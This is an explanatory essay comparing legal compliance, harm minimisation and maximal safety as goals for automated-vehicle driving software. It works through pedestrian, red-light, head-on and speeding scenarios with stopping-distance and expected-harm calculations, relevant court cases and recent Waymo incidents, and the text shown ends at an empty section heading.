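# Legal compliance, harm minimisation or maximal safety as the goal of automated driving

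## The three goals and the terms of the debate

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions, with no human driver supervising. In September 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless cars to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

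Developers of automated vehicles have to decide what the driving software should aim to do. It can aim to obey the law (legal compliance), cause the least total harm (harm minimisation), or make collisions as unlikely as possible (maximal safety). The three goals require much the same behaviour in most driving, but they conflict in a minority of situations, and engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about which goal should then take priority.

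### The vehicle and the traffic around it

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) quotes SAE's definition of an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, signalling and sounding the horn, but not choosing the destination or the timing of the trip. SAE calls the conditions in which a system can work, such as particular streets, hours or weather, its operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's cars are at SAE's level 4, which means that they do not rely on a person to step in when they are inside their domain. A car that drives itself well in one domain may fail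 in another, and Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, calls the contrary assumption the "ODD fallacy".

The motion planner is the part of the software that matters most here, because it chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The planner takes in the road ahead, signs and signals, other road users, obstacles, and areas the sensors cannot see. It predicts what the other road users will do and compares possible trajectories over a horizon of about ten seconds. It then picks the trajectory that does best on criteria set by its developers, converts it into steering, braking and accelerator commands, and updates the plan as the scene changes. The three goals are rival proposals for those criteria, whether developers write them in as limits or as penalties.

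Human drivers settle conflicts between safety, law and speed case by case, using experience and intuition. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that developers of automated vehicles have to settle these conflicts in advance and for every vehicle.

They also have to do so for mixed traffic, in which automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, expects mixed traffic to last for decades. A planner therefore cannot rely on everyone else to follow the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of technical methods, describes two ways of using the law to predict what others will do. The software can assume that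 they will obey, which narrows the range of possible futures, or it can look for signs that someone is about to disobey. Researchers have trained a neural network for the second approach, to classify whether a road user is likely to break a rule soon.

When two road users come into conflict, the initiator is the one whose action starts the conflict and the responder is the one who has to react. Researchers at Waymo built an experiment on this distinction, which the company's *Replaying real life* (2021) explains. Using reconstructions of real crashes, they ran separate simulations with their software in the place of each vehicle when two were involved. The initiator has often broken the law, but not always. Kusano and colleagues' examples of surprising actions that start a conflict include running a red light at high speed and making a sudden lane change, which most people encounter often.

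### The three goals defined

**Legal compliance** is the goal of obeying the law, and what it requires depends on how much law it includes. The narrow reading includes only the traffic code, the written rules of the road such as speed limits, signals and priority. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an onboard monitor based on this reading. The monitor compares a vehicle's path with the requirements derived from traffic law for the situation at hand, and flags each violation. The field tests put vehicles on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations, and the results cover 20 automated driving systems. The two main failures were misinterpreting right of way and breaking the rules attached to road markings.

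The broad reading covers the rest of the law that governs driving, including the duty of care, the necessity defence and the court decisions that interpret the code. D'Amato and colleagues defend it. Christian Gerdes, an engineer in the group, recalls in Stanford HAI's *Designing ethical self driving cars* that their project grew out of the question of whether Ford's corporate policy of always following the law applied to automated driving. The traffic code alone turned out to be a poor guide. Texas, for instance, requires drivers to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practical", which programmers cannot convert into a number without further guidance. A Texas appeals court gave some in *Leming v. Texas* (2016), holding that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

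The duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other road users, including those who are breaking a rule. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for US state traffic laws, requires every driver to take due care to avoid hitting a pedestrian, whatever its other provisions allow. A driver with a green light must therefore still take care to avoid hitting someone who is crossing against the signal.

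In a necessity defence, the defendant admits breaking a rule but argues that doing so was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater and imminent harm. A judge or jury decides afterwards whether the breach was justified, but the developers of a motion planner have to guess in advance which breaches a court would excuse.

The same manoeuvre can be lawful under one of the two readings and unlawful under the other. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, braking alone will not prevent a collision, and the oncoming lane is empty. A vehicle that crosses a double yellow line to miss the pedestrian has broken the traffic code, but on D'Amato and colleagues' account it has acted within the law, provided it can return to its own side or stop safely.

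**Harm minimisation** is the goal of taking, from the available actions, the one with the least expected harm summed over everyone affected. Expected harm is the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. If an action *a* gives person *i* a probability *p* of an injury of severity *s*, the planner looks for the action that makes the following sum smallest:

H(*a*) = Σ *pᵢ*(*a*) × *sᵢ*(*a*)

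The psychologist Joshua Greene called vehicles of this kind "utilitarian cars", after the moral theory that judges an action by the total good it produces. D'Amato and colleagues observe that this approach requires developers to predict the outcome of a collision accurately and to decide how much worse one outcome is than another. The calculation does not account for who caused the danger or who would have been unharmed had the vehicle done nothing, so harm minimisation may shift harm from one person to another whenever this lowers the total.

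**Maximal safety** is the goal of making any collision as unlikely as possible, even if the vehicle must give up speed, comfort or right of way. It mostly affects how the vehicle drives before a conflict arises. Suryana and colleagues give the example of a crosswalk with limited visibility, where slowing down protects a pedestrian who may or may not be there but holds up the traffic behind. A vehicle built for maximal safety slows down every time. The traffic code and the law around it balance safety against mobility, and D'Amato and colleagues take that balance to be the one society demands. Maximal safety gives mobility little or no weight. Taken literally, it would keep the vehicle in the depot, so any usable version has to give mobility some weight.

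An example with invented figures shows the difference between the last two goals. A cyclist veers in front of an automated vehicle, which can either brake in its lane or steer into the next lane, where a car is travelling. Braking leaves a 20% chance of hitting the cyclist, an injury that the developers score at 10. Steering avoids the cyclist but brings a 30% chance of hitting the car, with injuries scored at 3. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for braking and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for steering. A harm-minimising planner therefore steers, which shifts risk from the cyclist to the people in the car, who had no part in the conflict. If the aim is only to avoid a collision of any kind, braking is better, at 20% against 30%. A vehicle built for maximal safety would also have dropped back when the cyclist first came into view, and so would probably never have faced the choice.

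Sources often use "safety" and "harm minimisation" interchangeably. Hölzer describes safety as the car industry's highest value and in the next sentence refers to a "clear commitment to minimising harm". D'Amato and colleagues, in their rule on when a vehicle may set the traffic code aside, interpret harm as a collision of any severity, and reducing such collisions is also the aim of maximal safety. UN News (2026) reports that new global regulations will hold automated driving systems to "rigorous safety standards", a phrase that supporters of all three goals could accept.

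The distinction is also less clear across a whole fleet than in a single conflict. Hölzer warns that a system tuned to reduce the total number of crashes could still shift risk from vehicle occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. This could happen even if no planner weighed one person's injury against another's.

### Where the goals agree and where they part

The goals coincide in ordinary driving because the traffic code consists largely of instructions for avoiding collisions. D'Amato and colleagues find three basic responsibilities in the Uniform Vehicle Code: stay in the lane, keep a reasonable following distance, and drive at a reasonable speed. If a vehicle and everyone around it meet these responsibilities, the vehicle obeys the law, causes little harm and runs little risk of a collision. The legal scholar Henry Prakken, whose work they discuss, argues that the legal and ethical requirements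 on automated vehicles almost completely coincide, since both rest on the values of safety and efficiency. The remaining differences are of degree. A vehicle built for maximal safety would, for example, leave a longer gap than the law requires.

The three goals can call for different actions when another road user breaks a rule, for example when a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian steps out in the middle of a block. The traffic code gives the automated vehicle priority, but this is of little use once someone else has ignored it. It remains an open question how hard the vehicle should try to protect the person who broke the rule, and how much risk it may impose on others in doing so. Hölzer thinks that if dilemmas with unavoidable victims do occur on the road, most will begin with someone breaking the law.

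The goals also conflict when following a traffic rule is dangerous or obstructive. The danger may have no human cause, as when a tree falls across the lane and a double yellow line forbids the only way round it. More often, the rule only causes delay. Suryana and colleagues showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a video in which a vehicle comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with solid double yellow lines. The passenger has an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and there is no legal passing zone in sight. Nobody has broken a rule and no collision threatens, so the necessity defence would not excuse crossing the lines. Strict compliance and maximal safety both keep the vehicle behind the cyclist. Whether harm minimisation does too depends on whether it counts the passenger's lateness, or the risk that an impatient driver further back may try to overtake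 them both, as harm.

### From trolley cases to everyday driving

The debate began with much starker choices. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Automated vehicles seemed to turn this into an engineering question, because a programmer would have to decide beforehand, with time to deliberate, whether a car should hit the pedestrian in front of it or swerve into oncoming traffic. According to a literature review that Hölzer cites, the first publication to apply ethical theory to such decisions appeared in 2014. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, then collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About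 the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that how to program vehicles for accidents came to dominate public and academic discussion. Kirchmair (2023) notes that the trolley problem also influenced the report of the German Ethics Commission, which paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

Much of the debate has since moved to everyday driving, partly for technical reasons and partly because everyday situations arise more often. A trolley case specifies who will die on each track, whereas a planner works with probabilities. Hölzer writes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Suryana and colleagues argue that automated vehicles are unlikely to face stark life-and-death choices in routine operation, but constantly face situations with lower stakes and more considerations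 to balance, like the cyclist on the road with the double yellow lines. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair still defend trolley cases as a "laboratory of the mind" in a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, arguing that realistic detail makes it easy to lose sight of the moral question.

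## What each goal tells a vehicle to do when someone else breaks the rules

An automated vehicle is driving at the 50 km/h limit past a row of parked cars when a pedestrian steps out illegally between two of them, 15 m ahead. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues observe in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) that people often associate such scenes with unavoidable collisions. The sensors cannot detect the pedestrian any earlier, so the outcome depends mostly on how fast the vehicle was already going.

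### Whether the vehicle can stop

The vehicle travels some distance before its brakes take effect, and a further distance while it slows down. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a constant deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*

Suppose the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the deceleration is 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a good surface. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the vehicle covers 0.5 × 13.9 = 6.9 m while reacting and 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 m while braking, about 21 m in all. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the distances are 4.2 m and 5.0 m, about 9 m in all. The vehicle therefore stops well short of the pedestrian at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h.

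To find the speed at impact, subtract the reaction distance from the 15 m available. This leaves 8.1 m for braking, and the remaining speed *u* follows from:

*u*² = *v*² − 2*a* × 8.1 = 193 − 113 = 80

So *u* is about 8.9 m/s, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), a meta-analysis of 20 studies, estimates the risk of death at 5% for an impact at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. These figures are approximate, since the analysis found signs of publication bias, but they suggest a risk slightly above 5% here.

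The vehicle did not have to be going as slowly as 30 km/h to avoid the collision. Solving the first formula for speed, as Graubohm and colleagues do, gives the highest speed from which a vehicle can stop within a distance *s*:

*v* = √(*t*²*a*² + 2*as*) − *ta*

A vehicle travelling at 41 km/h can stop just in time to avoid someone 15 m ahead, but at the 50 km/h limit it would hit them at 32 km/h.

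### Braking or swerving

Now suppose that the vehicle could swerve across a solid centre line, but that a car is coming the other way. The probabilities that follow are illustrative. If the vehicle brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrian, with a 5% chance of one death. If it swerves, it misses the pedestrian but runs a 2% chance of a head-on crash, which would give each of two people, one in each car, a 20% chance of dying. The expected deaths are:

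- Braking: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- Swerving: 0.02 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.008

A harm-minimising planner swerves, because this cuts the expected deaths to about a sixth. It would not swerve if the chance of a head-on crash were above 12.5%, so it needs a fairly good estimate of that chance in a fraction of a second. Robotaxis often drive empty between trips, and then only the oncoming driver is at risk, which raises the threshold to 25%. An empty vehicle would therefore steer towards oncoming traffic in some cases where an occupied one would not, and the people in that traffic might object.

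Christian Gerdes told Stanford HAI that it is practically impossible to do this calculation instantly. The example assumes, for instance, that the pedestrian does not keep running into the path of the swerve.

Legal compliance requires the opposite. On the narrow reading, the vehicle may not cross the solid line, so it brakes in its lane. On the broad reading, it may cross if the oncoming lane is empty, but here it is not. D'Amato and colleagues consider almost the same scene and conclude that the vehicle should brake as hard as it can and steer only within its own lane. Their principles do not allow a vehicle to breach its duty of care to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. They define that duty partly as keeping a minimum distance, so they would rule out swerving closer than that to the oncoming car, even if a crash remained unlikely.

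The law may be less firm than this. Under Florida's jury instructions on necessity, jurors must decide whether the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused, and a defendant could argue that the harm avoided (0.05) outweighs the harm caused (0.008). California's instructions on reasonable care cite a ruling that drivers must swerve, as well as brake, where that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. D'Amato and colleagues chose a strict interpretation of the duty of care partly so that developers would not have to compare one person's injuries with another's. A manufacturer would also have reason to be cautious. Jenkins (2016), in *The “good enough” ethical setting for self-driving cars*, suggests that a judge might hold a car that steers away from five people and into one to have done harm, whereas a car that stayed on course did not aim at anyone.

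A July 2026 crash in Los Angeles shows how a conflict on the road can involve people in the oncoming lane who had nothing to do with it. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car struck a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle. Nothing indicates that the driver swerved to spare the pedestrian.

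Maximal safety would also favour swerving if the vehicle had reached this point at 50 km/h, because braking makes a collision certain and swerving carries only a 2% chance of one. But a vehicle built for this goal would have slowed before reaching the parked cars.

### Slowing down before anyone appears

How much the vehicle should slow down is harder to settle, because the pedestrian could step out at any distance. With the same reaction time and braking, the highest safe speed is 32 km/h if the pedestrian appears 10 m ahead, 20 km/h at 5 m and 10 km/h at 2 m. To be able to stop for anyone who might emerge, the vehicle has to keep slowing as it approaches each gap.

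Graubohm and colleagues simulated a vehicle that does this. They assumed a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s², none of which is a worst case. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, a vehicle passing 1 m from a large parked camper van had to start slowing about 20 m before it and briefly drop below 1 m/s. In a narrower street with a 30 km/h limit and three camper vans, the trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. With extremely pessimistic assumptions, including black ice and sprinting pedestrians, the same trip took 76 seconds.

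Even the slow vehicle in their main simulation would not have avoided every collision. Children can run much faster than 1.6 m/s, or jump out of a parked car, and a pedestrian can run into the side of a vehicle that has already stopped. Keeping further from the parked cars reduces the need to slow down, but oncoming traffic may leave no room for this. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers should not decide alone which of these collisions a vehicle need not be able to avoid, and call for a public debate.

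A planner can also slow down selectively. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a controller that uses visible cars and pedestrians to estimate how likely someone is to emerge from a hidden area, and sets the speed accordingly. In simulated streets, the controller was safer than ones that imitated common driving styles. This is a compromise between maximal safety and mobility, since the vehicle accepts a small risk where it judges that a pedestrian is unlikely to emerge.

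Another approach is to ask when the vehicle would be to blame, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua consider a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a vehicle approaches on green. The vehicle may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the vehicle is still at a safe distance, it must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later and is hit, the vehicle is not responsible.

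RSS is less clear about pedestrians who are hidden from view. Graubohm and colleagues found that its documents describe slowing for every hidden area as too defensive, but also hold the vehicle responsible for a collision unless it averages a lower speed than the pedestrian from the moment the pedestrian appears until the collision. This is very hard to achieve at normal speeds and could require driving at less than 10 km/h near parked cars.

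### When the law already requires a lower speed

A speed limit is only a maximum, so the law may not allow the 50 km/h that the comparison has assumed so far. The Uniform Vehicle Code forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" given the "actual and potential hazards then existing". A person hidden between parked cars is a potential hazard, so a vehicle that obeys the whole code may already have to slow down.

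Expectations are similar in other legal systems. In Germany, drivers may generally trust pedestrians not to run into the road, but according to Graubohm and colleagues this trust extends only to adults who show no clear sign of impaired judgement. In *Pedestrians*, part of its guidance for drivers, the Hong Kong Transport Department tells drivers to look out for people emerging from behind parked vehicles and to take care "even if the pedestrians are jaywalking".

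Courts have found drivers negligent even when they were driving below the speed limit. In the UK Supreme Court case *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), an oncoming car had hit a 13-year-old girl who stepped out from behind a school minibus on a country road in Scotland. According to Road Traffic Accident Law's *Jackson v Murray 2015*, the driver estimated his speed at 50 mph. The limit was 60 mph. He had seen the bus but had not slowed down. Lord Reed wrote that the driver would not have hit the girl if he had been driving at a reasonable speed and keeping a proper look-out.

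*Paramasivan v Wicks (2013)*, which Pedestrian Law Scotland summarises, is an even closer parallel to the scene with the parked cars. A boy of 13 ran between two parked cars into the path of a car travelling at 25 mph (about 40 km/h). The court held that the driver should have noticed a group of children nearby and slowed to about 15 mph, but it put 75% of the blame on the boy.

Without a warning of that kind, a court may expect much less. In *Rody v. Ross*, decided by the Louisiana Court of Appeal (1979), a driver was travelling at 15 to 20 mph in a 25 mph zone with cars parked on both sides when he hit a pedestrian who appeared 15 to 18 feet (about 5 m) ahead. There was no school or playground in the neighbourhood, and no children or other pedestrians were in sight. The majority found the driver not at fault, and one judge dissented. With the reaction time and braking used above, a vehicle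 would need about 6.5 m to stop even from 15 mph, so one built for maximal safety would have had to go slower than the court required.

Under the broad reading of the law, legal compliance is therefore closer to maximal safety where there are signs that someone may step out, such as a school bus or a group of children. A vehicle also less often has to choose between braking and swerving, since one that has slowed down can often stop. But the law requires reasonable care, and on an ordinary street with no one in sight, a vehicle may meet that standard while driving too fast to stop in time if someone stepped out.

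US regulators are now considering what reasonable care means for a driverless car. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle hit a 9-year-old who ran into the road between queuing cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The vehicle was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The child reported minor injuries.

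Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the vehicle hit the child at less than 6 mph and estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have done so at about 14 mph. This comparison covers how well the vehicle reacted, but not its approach speed of 17 mph. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into both. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) gives the purpose as finding out whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" with young pedestrians nearby at drop-off time, which involves more than whether it kept to speed limits.

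### A driver runs a red light

In some conflicts the safest response is to speed up. Suppose an automated vehicle enters a junction on green at the 50 km/h limit, and a car from the side runs the red light. The other car is one second from the point where their paths cross. The automated vehicle's front is 8 m from the other car's path, and the vehicle must travel 15 m in total for its rear to clear that path.

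At a constant speed the vehicle covers 13.9 m in that second, and the other car clips its rear. If it brakes at 7 m/s² it covers 10.4 m and ends up in the middle of the other car's path. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² it covers 15.4 m and gets clear, but reaches 61 km/h. (These figures leave out the reaction time, which would make an early decision more important.)

A planner that treats the speed limit as absolute cannot break it to avoid a collision. D'Amato and colleagues would allow a vehicle to do so, for example when braking would not prevent the collision. The necessity defence covers the violation, provided that speeding up does not endanger anyone else. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) lists a similar duty among the rules of RSS, under which a vehicle must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

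Harm minimisation and maximal safety also favour accelerating, so only the narrow reading of the law leads to a different action. This changes if a pedestrian is on the crossing at the far side of the junction. D'Amato and colleagues would then rule out accelerating if it breached the duty owed to the pedestrian, while a harm-minimising planner would compare the risk to the pedestrian with the risk to the people in the two cars. A vehicle built for maximal safety would have approached the junction more slowly, even on green, if it could not see down the side road.

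### A driver comes head-on

Jenkins imagines a driver who plays "chicken" with an automated vehicle by driving straight at it on the wrong side of the road. Should the vehicle put its passengers at risk to avoid a crash that the other driver is threatening to cause?

Suppose the vehicle carries two passengers and could leave the road for a rough verge, which would give each of them a 2% chance of dying. If it brakes in its lane instead, there is a 20% chance that the other driver fails to turn away, and a crash would give each of the three people a 20% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 for the verge and 0.2 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.12 for staying in the lane, so a harm-minimising planner takes the verge.

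Jenkins suggests "legality-adjusted aggregate harm minimisation", in which harm to a lawbreaker would count for less. That would make no difference in this example, because even if the other driver's death counted for nothing, staying in the lane would still cause 0.08 expected deaths among the passengers. The adjustment matters more where the vehicle can protect the lawbreaker only by putting other people at risk, and people disagree about whether fault should shift risk in this way.

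The narrow reading of the law requires the vehicle only to brake and keep to its side. Under the broad reading, the vehicle still owes the other driver a duty of care and should move aside if there is room, but not into a lane where it would endanger someone else. A vehicle built for maximal safety would give way as early as possible, but a driver who knows this can force automated vehicles aside whenever it is convenient.

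Head-on conflicts can happen without any such intention. According to Waymo's crash report, an SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes at high speed against the direction of traffic in September 2026 and hit a Waymo vehicle head-on after the Waymo had begun slowing to yield. The SUV's driver went to hospital with "alleged serious injuries". The Machine Record reproduces the report in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

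### The surrounding traffic is speeding

Sometimes almost everyone is breaking the same rule. Suppose the limit on a main road is 100 km/h and traffic is moving at 115 km/h. No single driver is creating an emergency, but the automated vehicle has to decide whether to keep up.

Under both readings of legal compliance, the vehicle must not exceed 100 km/h. D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code that justifies exceeding an absolute limit on the grounds that human drivers routinely do so, and the necessity defence does not apply without an imminent danger. Some in the industry favour what Gerdes calls "naturalistic driving", in which an automated vehicle speeds when surrounding drivers do. He told Stanford HAI that this has no legal basis.

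Under the other two goals, the best speed depends on the evidence about speed and crashes. With the reaction time and braking used above, stopping takes about 69 m from 100 km/h and 89 m from 115 km/h, so the faster vehicle needs almost 30% more road. But a vehicle slower than the surrounding traffic may cause more overtaking and more conflicts with drivers approaching from behind. Whatever its speed, a vehicle built for maximal safety could also leave a larger gap or take a quieter road.

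Matching other drivers' speed is harder to defend near a school than on a main road. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

### The scenes compared

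The table gives the behaviour that each goal favours, with legal compliance divided into its two readings.

| Scene | Legal compliance, narrow reading | Legal compliance, broad reading | Harm minimisation | Maximal safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out, car in the oncoming lane | Drive at up to 50 km/h; brake in lane | Slow down beforehand if there are signs of danger; brake in lane | Swerve, on the illustrative figures | Slow down beforehand, whether or not there are signs of danger |
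| Pedestrian steps out, oncoming lane empty | Brake in lane | Cross the line if braking is not enough | Cross the line if braking is not enough | Slow down beforehand; cross the line if braking is not enough |
| Driver runs a red light | Stay within the limit, even if this means a collision | Speed up if braking will not work and nobody else is put at risk | Speed up if this lowers the total expected harm | Approach slowly; speed up if this is the likeliest way to avoid a collision |
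| Driver comes head-on | Brake and keep to its side | Brake, and move aside if this endangers nobody else | Move aside if this lowers the total expected harm, even at some risk to passengers or others | Give way as early as possible |
| Surrounding traffic is speeding | Keep to the limit | Keep to the limit | Choose the speed with the least expected harm, which depends on the crash evidence | Choose the speed with the fewest expected collisions, and leave a larger gap |

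## The case for legal compliance

The narrow reading of legal compliance is hard to defend, because it can require a vehicle to accept a collision rather than briefly exceed a speed limit. The serious case for legal compliance uses the broad reading, and D'Amato and colleagues have made that case in the most detail. They claim that developers can learn from existing US law how a vehicle should behave when duties conflict, even in trolley-style dilemmas, with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

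### Driving as a social contract

Anyone who drives exposes other people to some risk and accepts some in return. Legislatures and courts have spent more than a century working out the terms on which people may do this. D'Amato and colleagues regard the result as a social contract, which includes everything in the broad reading of the law. Under the contractarian theory of ethics that they draw on, a person's only ethical duties here are the ones in the contract, so a driver or an automated vehicle that keeps to it has done everything that ethics requires.

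The vehicle therefore has no general duty to bring about the best outcome. D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code or the appeals cases that obliges a driver to consider a crash's overall effect on society. Each road user can demand only due care. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that people who follow the rules and take care of others should be able to expect to travel safely. A vehicle that swerves round a bicycle into a law-abiding driver's car defeats that expectation, even if the driver's injuries are lighter than the cyclist's would have been. The vehicle should do everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist without involving anyone else.

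The argument is weakest where it moves from law to ethics. D'Amato and colleagues reason that because legislatures and judges produced the contract, it should be an adequate guide to a vehicle's ethical duties as well as its legal ones. But legislatures and judges were thinking of drivers with human eyesight and reaction times. Road users might reasonably ask more of a vehicle that never gets tired or looks at a phone. A contract argument would then support whatever terms road users agreed on, which might not be the present ones.

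### The four principles

D'Amato and colleagues turn the contract into four principles, numbered 0, 1, 2A and 2B. The duty of care comes first, then avoiding collisions, then the traffic code.

Principle 0 requires a strict duty of care to every road user. The vehicle may not breach its duty to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another. This rules out swerving towards an oncoming car to spare a pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues link the principle to Judith Jarvis Thomson's conclusion from the trolley problem that a better total outcome does not justify violating someone's rights. They also make the practical argument that the principle contains the crash, because it stops a vehicle from deliberately causing a second collision to escape the first.

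Principle 1 allows the vehicle to set a traffic rule aside if it meets four conditions:

- Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe.
- The vehicle cannot avoid the collision while obeying the rules.
- The vehicle predicts that obeying the rule would lead to greater harm.
- Breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to anyone else.

If another road user comes closer than the duty of care allows but the planner does not predict a collision, the vehicle must still restore the distance by lawful means.

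Principle 2A requires the vehicle to obey explicit rules when no collision is imminent. For instance, the vehicle must stay within the speed limit while changing lanes, even where a human driver might briefly speed up. A developer who thinks a rule reduces mobility without improving safety should raise this with regulators.

Under Principle 2B, when a rule calls for judgement, the vehicle should choose manoeuvres that help it or other road users to make progress, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. For example, if the code forbids drivers to cross into the opposing lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction, the vehicle may treat a double-parked car as an obstruction and go round it when this is reasonably safe. The developer may also have a person make that judgement remotely. This makes the position less rigid than it first sounds, but a lot then depends on how single words are interpreted.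 It is unclear whether a cyclist riding at half the vehicle's speed, as in the scenario that Suryana and colleagues showed to experts, is also an obstruction.

### What the necessity defence covers

Principle 1 follows the necessity defence closely. D'Amato and colleagues take its elements from Florida's standard jury instructions:

1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
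2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
3. The threatened harm was real and imminent.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
5. The defendant committed the offence in order to avoid it.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

Crossing a double yellow line into an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian easily meets these conditions because it hurts nobody. But if the vehicle swerves into a lane its sensors cannot fully cover, it cannot estimate how much harm it is risking, and a court might call the manoeuvre negligent rather than necessary.

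The first element raises a problem for anyone who equates ethics with law, because a vehicle that created the emergency may lose the defence. D'Amato and colleagues say that it should still break the traffic rule to avoid injuring someone, because that is the ethical outcome, even though the law might not excuse the violation.

Courts may also be less generous than their account suggests. It quotes a judge's remark that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code", from *People v. Morris* (1987), a decision of the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California. But the court in that case rejected the necessity defence. Ronald Morris had ridden his motorcycle recklessly because he believed that his girlfriend was having a miscarriage at home. The judges upheld his conviction because he could have telephoned for help. The remark is an aside about drivers who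 are in medical danger themselves or, presumably, have a passenger who is. The court thought that such drivers should be able to argue necessity, but did not say that they would succeed.

The defence would be harder to apply to an automated vehicle in a medical emergency than to a driver in 1987, because the vehicle could usually call an ambulance at once. Principle 1 does not cover medical emergencies anyway, since it mentions only collisions.

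The Texas case about the fallen branch and the stray cyclist, which D'Amato and colleagues cite as *Leming v. Texas*, is officially *Leming v. State* (Court of Criminal Appeals of Texas, 2016). It arose when police stopped a weaving Jeep whose driver later pleaded guilty to driving while intoxicated. The judges took "practical" in the lane rule to mean sensible, so a driver who prudently moves over has not broken the rule and needs no defence. This is a safer basis for a motion planner than necessity, which requires an admission of guilt, but only four of the nine judges joined that part of the opinion.

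### Reasons to hold machines to the law

Even people who reject the social contract argument may want automated vehicles to obey the law so that others can predict the vehicles' behaviour. Traffic rules are precise partly for this reason. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), a case study of the Netherlands, notes that people need clear rules to coordinate safely, and that it is undesirable for each driver to reason from first principles. It also cites Surden and Williams, who argue that automated vehicles are especially hard to predict because ordinary people do not know how their software works. A pedestrian can learn the traffic code but cannot see the criteria a vehicle's software uses to compare trajectories.

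Another reason for legal compliance is democratic. A programmer who decides that 60 km/h is acceptable on an empty road with a 50 km/h limit sets the level of risk for everyone who lives beside that road, and for every vehicle in the fleet. D'Amato and colleagues think developers should have to argue for such a change openly, where regulators and the public can respond. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that people hold automated vehicles accountable through traffic law. He also thinks it fair to press manufacturers who say they do not program their vehicles for trolley problems. A vehicle in an unavoidable collision will do something, whether its developers chose that behaviour or it emerged from other rules.

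Vehicles that always complied with traffic law would also make it more effective. If a city lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, some human drivers will ignore the change, but every compliant vehicle will slow down once it has the new limit, and will then need less than half the distance to stop. D'Amato and colleagues consider such compliance a better tool for policymakers than rules that drivers may ignore, though they accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility. A badly drafted rule would also take full effect, because no driver would ignore it.

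### Whether law and ethics coincide

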